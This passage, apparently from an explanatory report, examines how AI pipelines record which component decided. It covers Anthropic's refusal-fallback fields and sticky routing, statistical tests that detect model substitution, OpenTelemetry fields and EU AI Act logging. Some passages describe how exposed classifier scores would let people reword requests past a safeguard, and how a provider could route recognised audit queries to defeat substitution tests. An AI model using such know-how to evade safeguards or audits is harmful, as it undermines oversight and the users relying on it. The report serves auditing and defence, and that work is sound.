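Randomness limits what a single re-run can prove. The auditors gave every model call a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. In a control where the judge could not see the score, all 600 of its replies were identical under two different scores, so the set-up could repeat a run exactly. But the same seeds did not always give the same replies after the server restarted. When the auditors ran the same Llama model on two machines, its verdicts matched in 97.5% of 479 paired calls. The evidence did not cause the other 12 or so disagreements. A shop that sees one verdict change should repeat the test before attributing the change to a component.

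Re-running also works only if the old model is still available. If the shop rents its judge model and the provider retires that version, the log is the only evidence left.

### A worked design: Anthropic's fallback interface

The interface that developers use to handle blocked requests to Claude models includes several of these fields. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as it stood in November 2026, describes four:

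- **Stop reason and category.** A blocked request returns the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy area: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. The category can be empty.
- **Switch marker.** If a second model takes over, a marker shows where in the answer this happened, names both models and gives the category of the refusal.
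- **Model field.** This names the model that produced the returned message, which may not be the one the developer requested.
- **Usage record.** This lists every attempt, including refused ones, with the number of tokens each used.

A developer needs more than one of these fields. After a successful fallback, the stop reason is the same as for any finished answer, and only the marker still gives the category of the refusal. A program that checks only the stop reason would miss the fallback.

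If a classifier stops the first model partway through an answer and the developer is not streaming the text, the interface drops the unfinished part and the second model starts from the beginning. The response then looks as if the classifier blocked the request before the first model wrote anything, and only the refused attempt's token count in the usage record shows that the model had started answering.

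For about an hour after a fallback, the interface keeps a record of which model answered. During that time, requests in the same conversation that allow fallback can go straight to the second model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. These turns have no marker because no model refused. The model field and the usage record identify the second model but not why it was used, so an investigator has to go back to the turn with the original refusal to find the reason.

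Suppose the shop builds its chat assistant on Fable 5. A customer's third message, about a toxic cleaning fluid, triggers the biology classifier, and her next seven messages are about a late parcel. If sticky routing applies throughout, Opus answers eight of the ten messages, but the conversation contains only one marker. An engineer who counts markers would conclude that Opus answered only one message. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) therefore advises developers to count each model's answers from the usage record.

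Anthropic has made the interface more informative since that guide appeared in June. In the guide's example, the marker showed the two models but not the reason for the switch. The guide also described a retry before the first word of a streamed answer as invisible, but the current interface puts a marker at the start of such an answer.

The documented fields still don't include the classifier's score, its threshold, its version or the text that triggered it, which may not be the user's own message. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, that it is also refining its safeguards by considering "trust signals". The safeguards might therefore block the same text for one customer and allow it for another, and comparing their messages would not reveal why.

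Error-monitoring software also misses refusals, because they count as successful responses. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge.

OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex was simpler. As of June 2026, OpenAI named the responding model in both the API request logs and the notice in its command-line tool. OpenAI's description mentions neither a reason code nor a record of each attempt.

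### Decision logs for users

Most users will never read a usage record. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services, proposes showing them a "filtered decision log" beside each answer. The log contains a short rationale and a ranked list of the sources the system consulted, each labelled high, medium or low in relevance.

The software ranks sources without asking the language model what influenced it. It converts each source, the answer and the model's reasoning steps into embeddings, then calculates

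score = 0.4 × similarity to the answer + 0.3 × average similarity to the reasoning steps + 0.2 × share of steps that resemble the source + 0.1 × directness

Directness falls as more reasoning steps come between the source and the answer. If there are no reasoning steps to compare, the weights become 0.8 for similarity to the answer and 0.2 for directness. In one example, an AI career adviser recommends a job in public policy, and the top source is the user's social media profile. Its score is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.74. A source with no similarity to the answer could still score 0.20 from directness alone.

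Anbalagan and colleagues state that the scores are "not causal attribution". A high score means that a source resembles the answer, so it doesn't reliably show which component decided when the answer gives the wrong reason. In the kettle case, the letter is about a thirty-day limit, so the thirty-day clause would probably rank first. The fraud score would probably rank near the bottom, because it is a bare number that isn't mentioned in the letter.

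The researchers tested the ranking in three invented scenarios. When they removed the top source and ran the system again, the new answer's similarity to the original was 0.72 to 0.78. When they removed the bottom source, it was 0.89 to 0.93. That is encouraging, but a random ranking would put the more influential of two sources first in all three scenarios one time in eight. The researchers also didn't re-run the system with nothing removed, which would show how much the answers vary anyway.

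In a trial, 46 of 50 people gave a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranking had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. Everyone saw the ranking, so there was no comparison group. The question also combined understanding with trust, and people could have approved just as much of a ranking that gave the wrong cause.

The design's most useful feature is a button that excludes a source and runs the system again. Without the social media profile, the career adviser recommended data science instead. Because this is an intervention, if the change persists over several runs, it is good evidence that the profile caused it.

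### Testing from outside which model answers

A label is only as reliable as the company that writes it, but outsiders can check a model's identity statistically, because two models rarely give the same mix of answers to the same prompts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, then calculate

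distance = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets

To see how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it.

Suppose each answer is a single token. The trusted copy answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the service gives each answer half the time. The average similarity is 0.58 between two answers from the trusted copy, 0.50 between two from the service, and 0.50 between one from each, so the distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

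In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical altered model about three times in four. The alterations included compressing the model to save memory and adding a hidden watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models.

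A difference could mean that the provider substituted another model, compressed the right one, or ran it with faulty settings. Some of the 11 services were further from the published model than a completely different model would have been.

Simpler methods are less reliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish original models from compressed versions by their writing, but the classifiers were correct only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name reveals at most its family, and a provider can change the answer with a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". The statistical test also had limits: it detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time.

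**Partial substitution.** A provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. In the example above, if the other model answers a tenth of requests, the service gives A 68% of the time. The distance falls from 0.08 to 0.0008 because it depends on the square of the difference between the two mixes. The tester would need far more answers to detect the substitution.

Honest providers may choose different random-sampling settings or add their own instructions, and *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a test against one reference set-up will wrongly flag such changes as a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated two earlier tests to allow for legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither could detect a 10% substitution.

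API-TAIL's own method examines individual answers. It runs the claimed model locally and calculates

z = (how surprising the answer is to the claimed model − how surprising its own answers would typically be) / standard deviation

Different settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts one setting, the temperature, to bring the scores as close to zero overall as possible. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the count is higher than legitimate settings would explain, it flags the service.

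The results depend heavily on the substitute. These are the shares of simulated audits that detected a 10% substitution in a service claiming to offer Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests:

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
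| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test flagged at most 6.9% of audits for each of the 26 services that the researchers considered honest. But the second row shows that a clean result can mean very little. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT models.

Other tests need only the answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits companies that resell access to other companies' models. With 250 requests per audit, it clearly distinguished 16 models from one another, including models within the Claude family. Those results are for providers that replace the model on every request. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, since models asked for a random number tend to differ in which numbers they return most often.

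*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider that recognises a test can defeat it by sending those queries to the model it claims to serve. Stronger checks need the provider's help. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare the overall distribution of answers from checks that use a shared random seed, which let an auditor with the model's weights examine individual outputs. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it ran, though providers would have to adopt it.

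Safety routing is particularly hard to detect with any of these tests because it affects specific topics instead of a random share of requests. An audit that asks about cooking and grammar would never trigger a biology classifier. Randomly sampling real traffic would also work poorly for rare safeguards. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for the invisible one in Fable 5, a random sample of 200 requests has only about a 6% chance of including at least one affected request.

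### Tracing standards and the AI Act

Records from different companies' components are easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises software monitoring, is developing such names for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for spans, which are records of single operations, such as a call to a model. The requested model and the responding model have separate fields, so the record can show that a different model responded. Other fields cover sampling settings and the reason a model stopped generating.

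The project has added more types of component over time, including a record for evaluations in version 1.38 and one for retrieval in version 1.40 (Greptime, 2026). The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August.

At the refund desk, these conventions would cover the judge and the letter writer fairly well. The override is ordinary code that calls no model, so the engineers would probably have to create their own fields to record its threshold and the times it did not fire. A team that records only the standard fields could therefore have a detailed trace of every component except the one that made the decision.

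Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring of the system in use. Other articles require providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to the same dates as the oversight duty, starting on 2 December 2027.

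Article 12 doesn't list the fields that most systems must record. For remote biometric identification, it sets a minimum that includes the input data for searches that led to a match. The minimum doesn't cover inputs for searches that found nothing, so it has the same gap as a gate that leaves a record only when it fires. A log could meet the general duty without showing which component decided a case, unless regulators or technical standards require more.

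### What visibility costs

Making a safeguard visible helps people test ways around it. If an interface returned the classifier's score, someone could reword a request, see the score fall from 0.84 to 0.79, and keep rewording in the same direction. With only a category, they would learn whether each attempt failed but not whether they were getting closer. This is a good reason to keep scores and thresholds out of public responses while making them available to auditors.

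Anthropic also charges for some refusals even when the model wrote nothing, to disrupt large-scale efforts to get round its safeguards. It limits these charges to biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, the categories where it measures few false positives. But an honest developer who resends a blocked request piece by piece to find the cause pays for those refusals too.

At the refund desk, a button that let customers rerun their claims without the fraud score would expose the override to fraudsters too. The shop could instead tell the customer that a fraud rule blocked her claim, and have an employee who can run that test review it. She could then contest the actual reason for the refusal without learning the exact threshold.

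Complete records also create a privacy risk. The refund desk's trace contains addresses, photographs and a history of suspected fraud, and a prompt may contain things the customer never expected anyone to keep. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version of the standard, gives privacy as a reason that tools that capture prompts and answers must let developers turn capture off. But with capture off, the shop could not rerun the judge on the same text.

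Anthropic avoids storing messages for sticky routing by keeping a hash (a short code calculated from the conversation) and the name of the model that answered. A hash can confirm that a copy of the text matches the original, but it can't be used to rerun the model. The shop could therefore keep full inputs for as long as a customer can dispute a claim, then delete them and keep the hashes, versions, thresholds and outputs.

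Notices work only if people read them, and people may learn to ignore them if most are false alarms. Users of Anthropic's apps who turn off automatic switching get a pause, which is harder to overlook than a label but interrupts their work whenever the classifier makes a mistake.
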